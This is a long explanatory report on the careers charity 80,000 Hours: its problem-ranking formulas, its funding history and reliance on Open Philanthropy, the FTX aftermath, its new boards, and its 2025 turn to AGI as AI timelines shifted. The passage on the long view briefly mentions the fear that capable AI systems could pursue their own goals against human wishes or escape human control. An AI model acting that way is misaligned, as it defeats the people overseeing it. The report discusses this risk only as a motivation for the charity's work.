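# 80,000 Hours: its funding, its turn to advanced AI and its job board

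## What 80,000 Hours is and how it chooses what to recommend

80,000 Hours is a London nonprofit that gives free career advice to people who want to do good with their work. Benjamin Todd and William MacAskill founded it in Oxford in 2011. It considers itself part of effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to find out how to help others most, and to act on what it finds. The nonprofit's largest funder is Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. Since early 2025, 80,000 Hours has put most of its effort into helping people work on the risks of advanced AI.

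80,000 Hours is named after the number of hours in a career of 40 hours a week, 50 weeks a year, for 40 years. It argues that, for most people, those hours are their best chance to do good. The staff accept that AI may cut many careers short, but say that somebody with only 20,000 hours left should still want to use them well.

Todd was a student wondering what to do after Oxford when he met MacAskill, a philosopher. The two formed a discussion group and gave lectures on the question, according to Y Combinator's *80,000 Hours (YC S15) Helps Top Graduates Choose Careers That Matter*. After a lecture in February 2011, several listeners dropped their career plans, and some asked for an organisation. The project started part-time. It was called High Impact Careers for about its first year, according to EA Forum's *80,000 Hours*. It hired full-time staff in 2012 and went through Y Combinator,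 an American programme for start-ups, in 2015. Until April 2025 it was legally part of Effective Ventures, a group of EA charities.

Anyone can read the advice, but the staff write it for English-speaking students and professionals, mostly between 18 and 45, who have unusual ability and are willing to compare good causes by size. 80,000 Hours says it focuses on these readers because it thinks that a few people do a large part of the good in the most important fields, and that those people tend to show promise when young.

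More than 50 staff run the services. The website and a book, which Penguin Random House reissued in a revised edition in 2026, explain the ideas. Staff also produce a podcast of long interviews, and a video team makes documentary-style films about AI risk. The career services team includes advisers who hold one-to-one calls and headhunters who send employers lists of candidates. It also runs the job board, which lists vacancies that the staff think are worth taking.

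### How it compares problems

Effective altruists call problems such as malaria, factory farming and nuclear war "cause areas". 80,000 Hours holds that choosing which one to work on matters more than anything else in a career. Its *How we rank the world’s most pressing problems (and why)* estimates that choosing well could increase a person's impact more than 100-fold.

The staff compare problems by their scale, neglectedness and solvability. Scale is how much better the world would be if someone solved the problem. 80,000 Hours' *How to choose which world problem to focus on* illustrates it with a calculation by the physicist David MacKay, who found that if nobody in Britain left a phone charger plugged in, the country would cut its energy use by at most 0.01%. Insulating homes would save roughly 1,000 times as much. Neglectedness is how few people and how little money the problem already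 has. It matters because the first people to work on a problem take the easiest opportunities, so if two problems are equal in size and one has ten times the resources, progress on that one is about ten times harder. Solvability is the fraction of the problem that would go away if the effort on it doubled. Ageing is enormous in scale and fairly neglected, but many scientists think it is very hard to slow, which counts heavily against working on it now.

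Open Philanthropy devised this way of comparing problems, and 80,000 Hours turned it into numbers with researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The quantitative version splits the good that one more person can do into three fractions:

$$\frac{\text{good done}}{\text{extra person}} = \underbrace{\frac{\text{good done}}{\text{\% of problem solved}}}_{\text{scale}} \times \underbrace{\frac{\text{\% of problem solved}}{\text{\% more resources}}}_{\text{solvability}} \times \underbrace{\frac{\text{\% more resources}}{\text{extra person}}}_{\text{neglectedness}}$$

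The middle terms cancel, so the product is the quantity on the left. Because problems differ so widely, the scores are logarithmic. Two extra points mean ten times as much, and the scorer adds the three scores instead of multiplying them. Global health and factory farming, for example, differ more than a thousandfold in neglectedness alone. The world spends about $300 billion a year on the first and under $100 million on fighting the second, according to 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*.

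The scores are less certain than they look. Solvability is mostly a judgement about the future, and the scores also depend on how broadly a problem is defined. For example, "malaria" will score higher than "global health" because malaria is one of the better parts of global health to work on. 80,000 Hours admits both points and asks readers to use the scores only to compare problems.

### How it compares jobs

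Within a problem there are still jobs to choose between. The standard formula, in the summary on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, is:

(role impact + career capital + supportive conditions) × personal fit

Role impact is the good that the job does directly. Supportive conditions are roughly whatever makes a job bearable over the years. Personal fit is how likely the person is to excel. It multiplies everything else, so an otherwise excellent job scores close to zero if the person would do it badly.

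Career capital is anything a person gains from a job that will let them do more good later. 80,000 Hours' *Which jobs put you in the best long-term position?* lists skills, connections, credentials, character and "runway" (savings to live on). The case for building it early is that people in most fields seem to peak between 40 and 50 and achieve little in their first couple of jobs. 80,000 Hours' *Career capital* reports this impression from an older series of articles.

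Role impact needs a correction before it goes into the formula. 80,000 Hours counts counterfactual impact, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the person. A surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations has not necessarily saved 100 lives, since the hospital would otherwise have hired another surgeon. Counterfactual impact can even be negative. 80,000 Hours' *Counterfactuals and how they change our view of what does good* gives the example of a bystander who pushes the paramedics aside and revives the patient, but causes a spinal injury that the paramedics would have avoided.

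Suppose Ruth, a 24-year-old statistician, has two job offers. One is from a malaria charity that has a strong runner-up. The other is from a health ministry that has advertised its post twice and found nobody. The ministry job does less good directly but comes with excellent training. She plans to stay two years in either job, and guesses that the ministry's training would add 10 units of good (an invented measure) to each of the eight years after that.

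| | Charity | Ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Good that Ruth would do each year | 100 | 40 |
| Good that would happen without her | 80 | 0 |
| Difference each year | 20 | 40 |
| Difference over two years | 40 | 80 |
| Later gain from career capital | 0 | 80 |
| Total | 40 | 160 |

The charity job scores much higher than the other job on direct impact, but much lower after the two corrections. If the charity's runner-up would manage only 30 units a year instead of 80, however, the charity job's total rises from 40 to 140 and the two jobs come out nearly level. Ruth's decision therefore depends on how good the runner-up is, and she has never seen that person's application.

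80,000 Hours ran into this difficulty with its own early advice, which emphasized replaceability, the argument that if you turn down a job, someone else will take it. In 2015 its *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* withdrew much of this argument. Employers often leave a skilled post empty when their first choice declines, and the first choice may be far better than the second. A runner-up who misses one useful job is also free to take another, which in Ruth's case would add something back to the charity's side of the comparison. So a person's true impact is smaller than it looks, but nobody can assume that it is close to zero.

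The same goes for harm. If half of the damage a job does would have happened anyway, taking the job still causes the other half. Most non-consequentialist moral theories, which judge acts by more than their results, forbid harming someone even if another person would do it otherwise. People who look only at results also have reasons to refuse a harmful job, since it can damage their character and reputation or encourage others to do the same. 80,000 Hours had at times used replaceability as a partial defence of taking harmful jobs. It apologised for oversimplifying, and for possibly having put people off good jobs at effective organisations, including 80,000 Hours itself. Since then, it has advised people to ask the employer what they would do if the offer were turned down, and otherwise to go by fit, career capital and the quality of the organisation's work.

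### The long view and the ranking of AI risk

80,000 Hours counts everyone's wellbeing impartially, including that of animals and people not yet born. It accepts longtermism, the view that improving the prospects of future generations is among the most important things anyone can do. It judges actions by expected value, so a 10% chance of solving a problem is worth as much as solving a tenth of it for certain. It also tells readers not to break ordinary moral rules in order to do more good.

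With these assumptions, anything that might end civilisation ranks higher, because the whole future would be lost too. Advanced AI is a candidate because of fears that very capable systems could pursue goals of their own against human wishes, or help a small group to seize power or design terrible weapons. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can. Transformative AI is AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. 80,000 Hours uses the two terms nearly interchangeably. A frontier AI company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, builds the most capable AI models.

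80,000 Hours scored ten problems with its new numbers in 2016, and AI risk came first. By those scores, AI risk was more than a thousand times as promising as health in poor countries, which came last, according to EA Concepts' *80,000 Hours focus area recommendations*. A thousandfold difference equals six points on the logarithmic scale.

Neglectedness accounts for part of that gap. The published rubric gives 8 points to a problem that attracts $10 million a year and none to one that attracts $100 billion. In the mid-2010s, AI safety had only just begun to draw donations in the millions.

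The long view affects the ranking through the score for scale, which equates different kinds of good. Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point earns the same score as saving a billion years of healthy life every year. 80,000 Hours calls such rates extremely uncertain, and readers with other values could change the assumptions in an online quiz. A rough calculation suggests how much weight this rate gives to future people. One per cent of the eight billion people now alive is 80 million lives, or about three billion years if each person has 40 left. Saving a billion years annually for three decades comes to 30 billion, about ten times as many. So a reader who cares only about people now alive would take about two points off the score, which is a large deduction. Such a reader could still put AI first if they accepted the guesses about how likely a catastrophe is and how much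 extra researchers could do to prevent it. Those guesses affect the ranking at least as much as the ethics do, and in 2016 there was little evidence to check them against.

### From earning to give to direct work

80,000 Hours was interested in global health early on, and it first became known for earning to give rather than for AI or extinction. Earning to give means taking a well-paid job, in finance for instance, and donating much of the salary. The founders led with this idea in their marketing because it was simple and journalists loved it, but the association became too strong. 80,000 Hours' *Our mistakes* recounts that at an EA conference in San Francisco in August 2014, staff found that many attendees knew them mainly as the people who recommended earning to give.

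80,000 Hours (2015) published a straw poll of four of its team in July 2015. It asked what share of altruistic graduates open to any career should earn to give for the long term, and they answered 10%, 15%, 15% and 20%. The main reason was that money had become less scarce. Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, planned to give away most of several billion dollars over the following decades, and EA organisations reported more trouble finding people than funds. That reasoning depends on the problem being addressed. 80,000 Hours conceded that someone who favours giving cash to the very poor, where more money always helps, should want more donors. Hurford replied in *Peter Hurford thinks that a large proportion of people* that the right share for the movement as a whole was nearer 50%, perhaps even 80%.

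For years, the 80,000 Hours website featured Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, as a prominent example of earning to give. FTX collapsed in November 2022, and 80,000 Hours has since said that featuring him was a mistake it deeply regrets.

The move into AI was gradual. In its annual review, 80,000 Hours (2016) categorised the 32 career changes from 2015 and 2016 that it rated highest. Half led to EA organisations and five to earning to give. Only four led towards AI, with two people going into safety research, one into building the field and one into graduate study of machine learning. The staff had also found a mentor for a group of 46 people with suitable technical degrees who wanted to do safety research.

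Frances Ding's case in that review illustrates the whole method. She was a Harvard undergraduate who had planned to go to medical school. She came to doubt what she would add as "one of many almost identically trained doctors", judged AI safety more neglected, and turned to machine learning. She said that her plans would have been very different without 80,000 Hours. The staff agreed, but acknowledged that other contact with EA might have led her away from medicine anyway.

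80,000 Hours found it harder to change its message than its ranking. The 2015 post still recommended consulting to graduates unsure of their direction, because it builds career capital. By the end of 2017 the staff worried that readers had taken this too far. Consulting builds career capital that is useful in many fields, but someone already set on working on AI or pandemics usually does better by building specialist skills in that field. The current guide moves somewhat back towards general training. 80,000 Hours' *Career capital* opens with Kate, who joined a nonprofit straight from university, stopped progressing and went back to the corporate world to train.

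Slogans caused the same problem. 80,000 Hours used to talk about "talent gaps" rather than funding gaps, but found that the phrase confused people and switched to naming particular skills. *The career and the community* (2019), an outside critique, objected that readers would now focus on skills and undervalue networks and credentials.

From about 2017 to 2019, the most engaged readers of 80,000 Hours came to think it cared about little besides AI. In early 2020 a staff member, Brenton Mayer, informally polled several of them and compared their answers with his colleagues' views. The readers thought that 80,000 Hours valued AI careers, relative to its other long-term priorities, two to five times as highly as it really did. The staff responded by publishing broader lists of problems and careers, and a podcast episode that aired doubts about the movement's focus on AI. By July 2022 they worried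 instead that their recent articles had made AI seem less of a priority than they believed it was.

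## Who pays for 80,000 Hours

80,000 Hours gives its advice away for free and is funded by donations. By January 2026 it had received about £45 million, according to 80,000 Hours' *Our donors*. Most of this came from Coefficient Giving, nearly all of it when the grantmaker was still called Open Philanthropy. The grantmaker's money comes mainly from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and of the software company Asana. Open Philanthropy's *Governance* explains that the grantmaker only recommends grants, which other bodies pay, most often the Good Ventures foundation.

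80,000 Hours spent about $60,000 in 2012, when it had less than one full-time member of staff. It spent $470,000 in 2016 and $10.38 million in 2024, when it had the equivalent of 31 full-time staff. 80,000 Hours' *Financial accounts* list a 2025 budget of $10.43 million, including $4.71 million for staff, $2.83 million for marketing and $0.91 million for rent and offices. According to its review of 2023 to mid-2025 (80,000 Hours, 2025), the organisation decided later in 2025 to cut marketing to about $1 million a year, because it had found in an internal analysis that its advertisements cost more per promising user than it wanted.

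### The grants

Open Philanthropy listed 13 grants to 80,000 Hours.

| Award | Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | General support | $1,125,000 |
| 2018 | General support | $510,000 |
| February 2019 | General support | $4,795,803 |
| February 2020 | General support | $3,457,284 |
| May 2022 | General support | $1,250,000 |
| June 2022 | Marketing | $3,000,000 |
| January 2023 | General support | $1,200,000 |
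| 2023 | Marketing | $2,492,000 |
| May 2023 | General support | $5,575,238 |
| October 2023 | General support (two grants) | $4,250,000 |
| October 2023 | Marketing | $2,400,000 |
| October 2024 | General support | $6,600,000 |
| 2025 | Marketing | $2,700,000 |
| **Total** | | **$39,355,325** |

The total is roughly £30 million, and more than a quarter of it was for marketing.

Other published figures are much smaller. 80,000 Hours sorts its donors into brackets and puts Coefficient Giving in the top one, "over £20 million", which has no upper limit. The EA Forum article on 80,000 Hours gives a total of over $9.8 million as of mid-2022, which matches the first four grants but leaves out the two that Open Philanthropy had just made.

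Even $39.4 million may now be too low. 80,000 Hours lists 2026 as a year in which Coefficient Giving donated, but none of the 13 grants dates from 2026. The 2026 payment could be a new grant or a late instalment of an old one.

### The first grant and the matching formula

Open Philanthropy explained its first grant, of $1.125 million, much more fully than the later ones. Open Philanthropy (2017) expected the money to pay for about four junior staff, salary rises of around 30% from a low base, and advertising. It would release most of the advertising money in the second year, and only if the first year's results were good.

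Nick Beckstead, who investigated the grant, based his case on changes in people's careers. 80,000 Hours had reported about 1,500 "impact-adjusted significant plan changes" since 2011, about 900 of them in 2016. These totals are weighted. Staff counted a change as 1 if it was worth about as much as a Giving What We Can pledge (a promise to give away at least a tenth of one's income), and as 10 or 0.1 if it was much better or much worse. Each unit of the weighted total had cost £472 on average.

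Beckstead was fairly confident that at least half of the units were meaningful and valuable. If the other half were worth nothing, each valuable unit would have cost £944. Someone who earns £30,000 a year and keeps the pledge gives that much away in about four months, so the grant could look like good value even if many of the units didn't count.

The harder problem was that some of these people would have changed their plans anyway. Open Philanthropy found some of 80,000 Hours' documents "salesy" and thought they claimed too much credit and understated the role of the rest of the EA community. Many of the biggest successes also seemed to have come from personal networking, which would be hard to scale. Open Philanthropy still judged the work likely to be cost-effective overall.

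Beckstead's checks were fairly informal. He had followed 80,000 Hours for several years and knew the EA community. He spot-checked documents the staff gave him and talked to the chief executive. The staff reviewed the write-up before Open Philanthropy published it.

Open Philanthropy announced in advance how it would set the next grant. It would give the smallest of three amounts. In millions of dollars:

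$$\text{2018 grant} = \min\,(1.25,\;\; D,\;\; 3.75 - B)$$

Here $D$ is what other donors gave in 2017 and $B$ is what 80,000 Hours had in the bank. The first term is a simple cap, and the last keeps the organisation from building up reserves. When the middle term is the smallest, Open Philanthropy matches other donations dollar for dollar. It never gives more than all the other donors together gave the year before.

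Open Philanthropy guessed that the formula would produce between $750,000 and $1.25 million. It produced $510,000 because donations from others were the smallest of the three amounts, as Open Philanthropy explained when it renewed its support. Matching doubles the effect of any rise or fall in those donations, so another $240,000 from other donors would have given 80,000 Hours $480,000 more to spend.

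The $510,000 is hard to reconcile with 80,000 Hours' own accounts, which show $2.03 million of income in 2017, about $900,000 more than Open Philanthropy's grant. This may be because some gifts that arrived early in 2017 belonged to the previous winter's fundraising.

### Bigger grants with shorter explanations

The 2019 grant was more than nine times the size of the 2018 one and twice what 80,000 Hours spent that year, so the old ceiling clearly no longer applied. By then Open Philanthropy was trying out a committee of its own staff and trusted outside advisers to decide how much its largest EA grantees should get. The members read and discussed material from the organisations, and each proposed a way to divide a fixed budget. Open Philanthropy then averaged the proposals. It set the 2020 grant this way, which probably explains why the sum was as exact as $3,457,284.

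Open Philanthropy's *Committee for Effective Altruism Support* explains that the grantmaker wanted a committee because its staff found it hard to understand each organisation well enough to hold it to account, given how much of the funding they provided. Staff also thought that individual donors sometimes overestimated how deeply they had investigated. These are reasons to be cautious about treating a large Open Philanthropy grant as proof of quality. The committee reduced the weight of any one person's opinion, but its members were still what Open Philanthropy called "a small set of close-in people".

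Open Philanthropy closed the committee in February 2022 and passed its work to two internal teams. The following month Claire Zabel, who worked on its grants for building the longtermist part of EA, set out plans to expand in *Update from Open Philanthropy's Longtermist EA Movement-Building team* (2022). She regretted not pushing harder for promising opportunities that were hard to evaluate, and worried about favouring projects just because they had impressive numbers. She also named marketing for good EA and longtermist content as something to fund. Three months later, Open Philanthropy gave 80,000 Hours the $3 million for advertising described in *80,000 Hours — Marketing (2022)*.

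Open Philanthropy published only a few sentences about each of its general-support grants from 2022 to 2024, which total almost $19 million, and gave no reasons or reservations. Outsiders can read a detailed argument for the $1.1 million granted in 2017, but almost nothing about the $6.6 million granted in 2024. Open Philanthropy's staff may well have done more analysis than they published, and they ran surveys on what had influenced people in the field.

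The stated purpose of the grants changed too. In 2017 Open Philanthropy described its support as a way to expand the EA community, and in 2018 as part of its interest in EA. Its description of the 2020 grant refers instead to a community of people working to reduce global catastrophic risks, such as engineered pandemics or AI that escapes human control. From October 2023 the label was "Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building". Open Philanthropy says the team behind it was previously called "Effective Altruism Community Growth (Longtermism)".

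The date of the change is uncertain because Open Philanthropy's database now files all 13 grants, including the 2017 one, under the newest label, and staff may have reworded other old entries. But the direction is clear enough. A reader who went into global health would have counted as a success for a programme to expand EA, but would do little for one that aims to prevent catastrophes. After the renaming in 2025, Coefficient Giving divided the team's work between a fund for navigating transformative AI and another for global catastrophic risks. The next section considers whether the funder's priorities caused 80,000 Hours to change its own.

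### How much depends on one funder

A simple way to estimate how much 80,000 Hours depends on Open Philanthropy is to compare what Open Philanthropy awarded with what 80,000 Hours received and spent. The figures are in millions of dollars.

| Year | Open Philanthropy awards | 80,000 Hours' income | 80,000 Hours' costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 4.25 | 4.72 | 6.66 |
| 2023 | 15.92 | 17.80 | 9.09 |
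| 2024 | 6.60 | 12.74 | 10.38 |
| Total | 26.77 | 35.26 | 26.13 |

Over the three years, the awards slightly exceeded costs and made up about 76% of income. Single years are much less informative. The awards equalled 175% of costs in 2023 and 64% in 2024, but this doesn't show that dependence on them fell by more than half.

One reason for the mismatch is that grants pay for later work. Open Philanthropy made no award in 2021, and 80,000 Hours took in only $1.21 million that year but spent $3.41 million, presumably drawing on the large grants of 2019 and 2020. An award from October 2024 likewise paid mostly for 2025. If all of it did, and nothing was left over from before 2022, Open Philanthropy's share of costs in these three years drops to 77%.

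80,000 Hours also raised money for plans that it did not fully carry out. It budgeted $14.51 million for 2023 but spent $9.06 million, according to the 2024 edition of its *Financial accounts*. Marketing cost half of what staff had planned, and rent and offices cost a third. The unspent money stayed available for later years.

The organisation's public appeal in December 2023 provides a rough check on Open Philanthropy's share of the funding. By then Open Philanthropy had agreed to pay 80% of the general budget for the nine months to mid-2024, and it was paying for marketing separately. If the same terms had applied to everything 80,000 Hours spent in 2024, Open Philanthropy would have paid about 85% of the total. So a fair estimate of its share in recent years is between three quarters and nine tenths.

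Open Philanthropy's share used to be lower. Its awards equalled about 45% of 80,000 Hours' income in 2017 and 2018, and about 61% from 2019 to 2021. These figures are rough, for the reasons above, but the rise is large.

80,000 Hours used the appeal to seek a wider range of funders, which it said it valued. It asked for $1.2 million, the fifth of its general budget that remained after it drew on some reserves. One reader asked why small donors should support an organisation that Open Philanthropy would probably keep going anyway, when people who cared about other causes had no comparable service. Staff replied that they had been interested in longtermism for several years before the first Open Philanthropy grant. They agreed that someone who thought the problems 80,000 Hours focused on were less pressing could reasonably give elsewhere, and they welcomed competitors. 80,000 Hours later closed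 the round, and by mid-2025 it was not fundraising.

80,000 Hours has some protection if its main funder leaves. At the time of the appeal, it aimed to hold enough in reserve to run its basic operations for 12 months. Effective Ventures' *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements* (2025) lists the loss of Open Philanthropy's money among the group's main risks, and the trustees expected ample warning before any cut. A year's notice would allow an orderly reduction, but no other donor has given more than £2 million in total, which would cover about three months of the 2025 budget.

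### The other donors

The second-largest donor is anonymous and has given between £1 million and £2 million. Donors who have given between £400,000 and £1 million include the Laidir Foundation, the philanthropist Luke Ding and Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX. This group also includes 80,000 Hours' staff, who have given up part of their salaries every year since 2017. Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers who built Skype, has given between £100,000 and £400,000 in several instalments, most recently in 2024.

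80,000 Hours says it has never accepted corporate donations in exchange for promotion. No frontier AI company appears on its list of donors who gave over £25,000, although several donors on the list are anonymous.

Delo nearly became a much bigger funder of the field. Karnofsky's *Co-funding Partnership with Ben Delo* (2019) announced a plan for Open Philanthropy to fund grants jointly with him, but Open Philanthropy dropped the plan after prosecutors charged him. It had already told a few grantees that some of their money would come from Delo, and Moskovitz and Tuna ended up providing all of it. Delo's gifts to 80,000 Hours were separate and date from before 2020.

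Sam Bankman-Fried gave 80,000 Hours between £100,000 and £400,000 before 2017. His donations were small compared with the later grants, but they made up between about a tenth and two fifths of its income from 2012 to 2016, which was about $1.5 million (roughly £1 million at the exchange rates of the time). His trading firm, Alameda Research, gave another £50,000 to £100,000 in 2018 and 2019.

### What the FTX collapse changed

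When FTX collapsed in November 2022, 80,000 Hours had little FTX funding to lose. Neither FTX nor the FTX Foundation appears on its list of large donors. The collapse harmed it through its reputation, leadership and parent group. 80,000 Hours' *Regarding the collapse of FTX* (2022) records that staff removed their praise of Bankman-Fried, and later removed links recommending his foundation as a place to work or apply for funding.

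The parent, Effective Ventures, consisted of a British and an American charity that housed many EA projects. In *EV updates*, Zachary Robinson announced for the group that the two charities had agreed to pay the FTX bankruptcy estate $26,786,503, equal to everything they had both received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. The British charity's part was about $4.25 million, according to a Charity Commission report that habryka quotes in *habryka's quick takes*. Robinson told donors that the group would not use new gifts to pay the settlement. He also reported that Mintz, a law firm the group had hired to investigate, had found no evidence that anyone at Effective Ventures knew of the fraud.

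80,000 Hours also lost its chief executive, Howie Lempel, who left to run its British parent charity on an interim basis. Brenton Mayer stood in for him. In October 2023 Lempel decided not to come back, and Niel Bowerman took over in January 2024. 80,000 Hours later acknowledged that more than a year of temporary leadership had made it difficult to make ambitious long-term plans.

The crisis also showed that, because the projects belonged to the same legal bodies, a claim against Effective Ventures over one project's donor could affect all the others. 80,000 Hours announced in December 2023 that it would leave, partly to reduce these legal, financial and reputational ties, and Effective Ventures decided to spin off its other projects too. 80,000 Hours became independent on 1 April 2025. Three months later, Effective Ventures still held almost £1 million in its 80,000 Hours fund.

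### Who governs it now

Two new British bodies replaced the parent. 80,000 Hours Limited, a nonprofit company, employs the staff and runs the services. The 80,000 Hours Foundation, a registered charity, handles donations and owns the intellectual property. 80,000 Hours (2025) named seven people to the two boards.

| Member | Board | Main post when the boards formed |
|---|---|---|
| Konstantin Sietzy | Company | Deputy director of talent and operations at the UK government's AI Security Institute |
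| Alex Lawsen | Company | Senior programme associate at Open Philanthropy |
| Joshua Rosenberg | Company | Chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute |
| Emma Abele | Company | Former chief executive of METR, which evaluates AI models |
| Anna Weldon | Both | Chief operating officer of the Centre for Effective Altruism |
| Susan Shi | Charity | General counsel of Effective Ventures |
| Katie Hearsum | Charity (chair) | Chief operating officer of Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors |

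Most of the members came from EA organisations or from work on AI, and some had close ties to the old group. Weldon had sat on the board of Effective Ventures, and Shi was about to join Weldon at the Centre for Effective Altruism.

The Charity Commission's *80,000 Hours Foundation* entry lists the charity's legal purposes as career advice for people up to the age of 25, public education about working in the charity sector, and research into the relief of poverty. AI, the charity's current focus, is not among them, though advice about jobs at AI safety charities would seem to fit under education.

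Open Philanthropy staff have also helped govern 80,000 Hours. Zabel was a trustee of its British parent charity until March 2024, and her Open Philanthropy colleague Eli Rose was one of the charity's three trustees in the year 80,000 Hours left. Effective Ventures disclosed that both had significant influence over some of Open Philanthropy's funding decisions on several of the charity's projects, but did not name the projects. The charity kept a register of interests and asked trustees to declare conflicts at the start of every board meeting. There is no evidence that the overlap changed the size of any grant to 80,000 Hours, but it meant that the same people could judge the group as funders while being responsible for it as trustees.

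A smaller overlap remains between Open Philanthropy and 80,000 Hours. Lawsen, who used to manage 80,000 Hours' advisers, was working for Open Philanthropy when he joined the company's board. He had one of that board's five votes and no seat on the board of the charity that receives the donations, but the company's board oversees how 80,000 Hours spends the money.

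## Why 80,000 Hours made advanced AI its focus in 2025

In March 2025, 80,000 Hours announced that it would put its "proactive effort" into helping people work on a safe transition to a world with AGI. It had ranked AI risk first for nine years, and its advisers already favoured people who wanted to work on it. It now decided to stop giving much staff time to anything else.

The staff's argument, in 80,000 Hours' *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025), runs roughly as follows:

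1. Frontier AI companies may build AGI soon, and much sooner than most of the staff would have predicted five years earlier.
2. Societies have not yet settled their laws and norms about AGI, so people can still influence them.
3. The risks are large, and fairly few people work on reducing them.
4. 80,000 Hours is in a position to bring in more people while there is still time.

The staff concluded that most of the very best ways to do good with a career now involve helping the transition to advanced AI go well. They called their decision to focus on AI a bet that might not pay off, and said that not everyone who wants to do the most good should work on it.

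Part of this argument reuses the older method. A problem is neglected if few people work on it, and unsettled laws make it more solvable. The first premise is new, because none of the three scores from 2016 measures how soon a problem will arrive.

80,000 Hours uses "making AGI go well" to mean more than keeping control of AI systems, because its staff also worry that bad values could become permanent. One reader of the announcement feared that humans in full control of a very powerful AI would farm animals on a far greater scale. A staff member replied that they chose the phrase partly to include such dangers.

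80,000 Hours set four goals for 2025. It planned to form deeper views about the biggest risks and what to do about them, and to explain to the public why and how to help. It also planned to connect more people with jobs by expanding its headhunting, approaching promising people directly and drawing attention to the best vacancies. Finally, it planned to build a faster internal culture, with more automation and more staff, especially writers. The goals were for that year only, but the staff intended the new direction to last.

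### What stopped and what stayed

80,000 Hours more or less stopped researching careers in other cause areas. It told readers to expect no new articles on topics unrelated to AGI "for the foreseeable future", and said it would do less to build the EA community. It suggested that someone else might set up a careers service for biosecurity or nuclear security.

80,000 Hours kept its old articles and recordings online but made them less prominent. In September 2026, the site menu on its page *How to use your career to mitigate AI risk* still listed factory farming, global health and climate change among the "core problems". The organisation also went ahead with a general career guide in book form. It kept some vacancies in other fields on its job board but raised its standard for them, and cut them further in July 2026.

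The staff decided what work to keep based on how much it would help AI go better, whether or not the work was about AI. Pandemic prevention qualifies because AI could help someone design a pathogen.

The change affected some services more than others. Listing a job at a malaria charity takes little away from the search for AI jobs, but a writer who spends a month on malaria has a month less for AI. The podcast changed a great deal. One of its hosts, replying to readers of the announcement on the EA Forum (80,000 Hours, 2025), said that only about 12 of its 38 main episodes in 2024 were about AI, and that the staff expected to raise that to around 80% over the next two years. At the same output, episodes on everything else would fall from about 26 a year to about eight. The host had loved making episodes about global health and insect welfare, and was very sad to do fewer of them.

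### The forecast behind the decision

In its original announcement, 80,000 Hours called AGI by 2030 "plausible". On the Forum, it supported this with an analysis by the research group Epoch AI of what might limit the growth of AI models. It also cited the views of insiders at AI companies, a review of the arguments for and against early dates for AGI, and a forecast from Metaculus, a website that pools people's predictions.

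The Metaculus forecast was weak evidence. As one reader pointed out, the question counts an AI as general if it can pass tests of coding and general knowledge, assemble a complicated model car and imitate a person. None of these tasks takes days or weeks, or shows whether the AI could learn a new job as quickly as a human. Niel Bowerman, the chief executive, agreed that the question was "a mediocre proxy". He had included it mainly to show how far opinion had moved. The forecast was about 2057 in March 2022 and 2030 three years later. The staff mostly used Google DeepMind's definition of AGI among themselves, but they had cut the footnote about it to save space, so readers saw the forecast date without a definition of AGI.

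Opinion then moved back. Rob Wiblin, a host of the podcast, went through the reasons in January 2026. AI companies had trained models to reason by rewarding right answers in mathematics and coding, and many people hoped that the skill would carry over to messier tasks such as booking a flight. Mostly it didn't. More than two thirds of the improvement seemed to come from letting the models think for longer, and the world did not have enough chips to keep extending that time at the same rate. Over the year, the Metaculus forecast for strong AGI moved from July 2031 to November 2033, according to Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*

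In January 2026, 80,000 Hours replaced the phrase "AGI by 2030" in the announcement on its website with "AGI within the next decade". The staff explained in a footnote that they now thought AGI more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than by 2030, with neither period above 50%. Readers who see only the main text may think the new forecast led to the 2025 decision to focus on AI.

In a strategy document of May 2026, 80,000 Hours gives a still later date, expecting that AI will be able to do the most economically valuable intellectual work "likely by 2040", and perhaps much sooner. The staff chose a cautious date to keep the document from becoming outdated, and warned readers not to treat it as their current view, so it does not mark another delay in their forecast. "Likely" is also a stronger claim than "plausible", which naturally makes the year later.

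By July 2026, Wiblin's own forecast for when AI could do all of the research needed to improve AI had moved about a year earlier. Many people expect that milestone to lead quickly to AGI.

| Wiblin's reaction to full automation of AI research | In January 2026 | In July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| He would be shocked | 2027 | 2026 |
| He can imagine it | 2028 | 2027 |
| He finds it plausible | 2029 or 2030 | 2028 |

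In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin (2026) said that useful AI agents had arrived about a year before he expected them, and that AI companies' revenue had grown faster than almost anyone had predicted. Anthropic had reported that AI was significantly speeding up its research. Wiblin had also overestimated how expensive it would become to have AI think for longer. But AI was still bad at messy work such as running a shop, and he saw a real chance that the transition to advanced AI would take until the mid-2030s. These are one host's opinions, not an official forecast, but they show how quickly a well-informed person at 80,000 Hours can change his mind in either direction.

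### How far the argument depends on the date

80,000 Hours first put AI at the top of its list when most of its staff expected AGI much later than they did by 2025, so the ranking does not depend on AGI arriving soon. For nine years the staff ranked AI first while still writing about other things. They shifted to working almost entirely on AI because they came to expect AGI sooner.

Work on AI safety is worth less today if AGI is far away. If AGI arrives in 2045, somebody could start a career in AI safety in 2035 and still be in time. Governments would have two decades to write laws, and many more people would have joined the field by then without encouragement from 80,000 Hours.

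An example with invented numbers shows roughly how much the revisions matter. Suppose a writer can produce either an article about AI careers or one about another problem. The second article is worth 3 units of good regardless of when AGI arrives, while the AI article is worth more the sooner AGI arrives.

| AGI arrives | Value of the AI article | Chance, on an early forecast | Chance, on a later forecast |
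|---|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 10 | 40% | 25% |
| From 2030 to 2035 | 6 | 30% | 35% |
| After 2035, or never | 2 | 30% | 40% |
| **Expected value** | | **6.4** | **5.4** |

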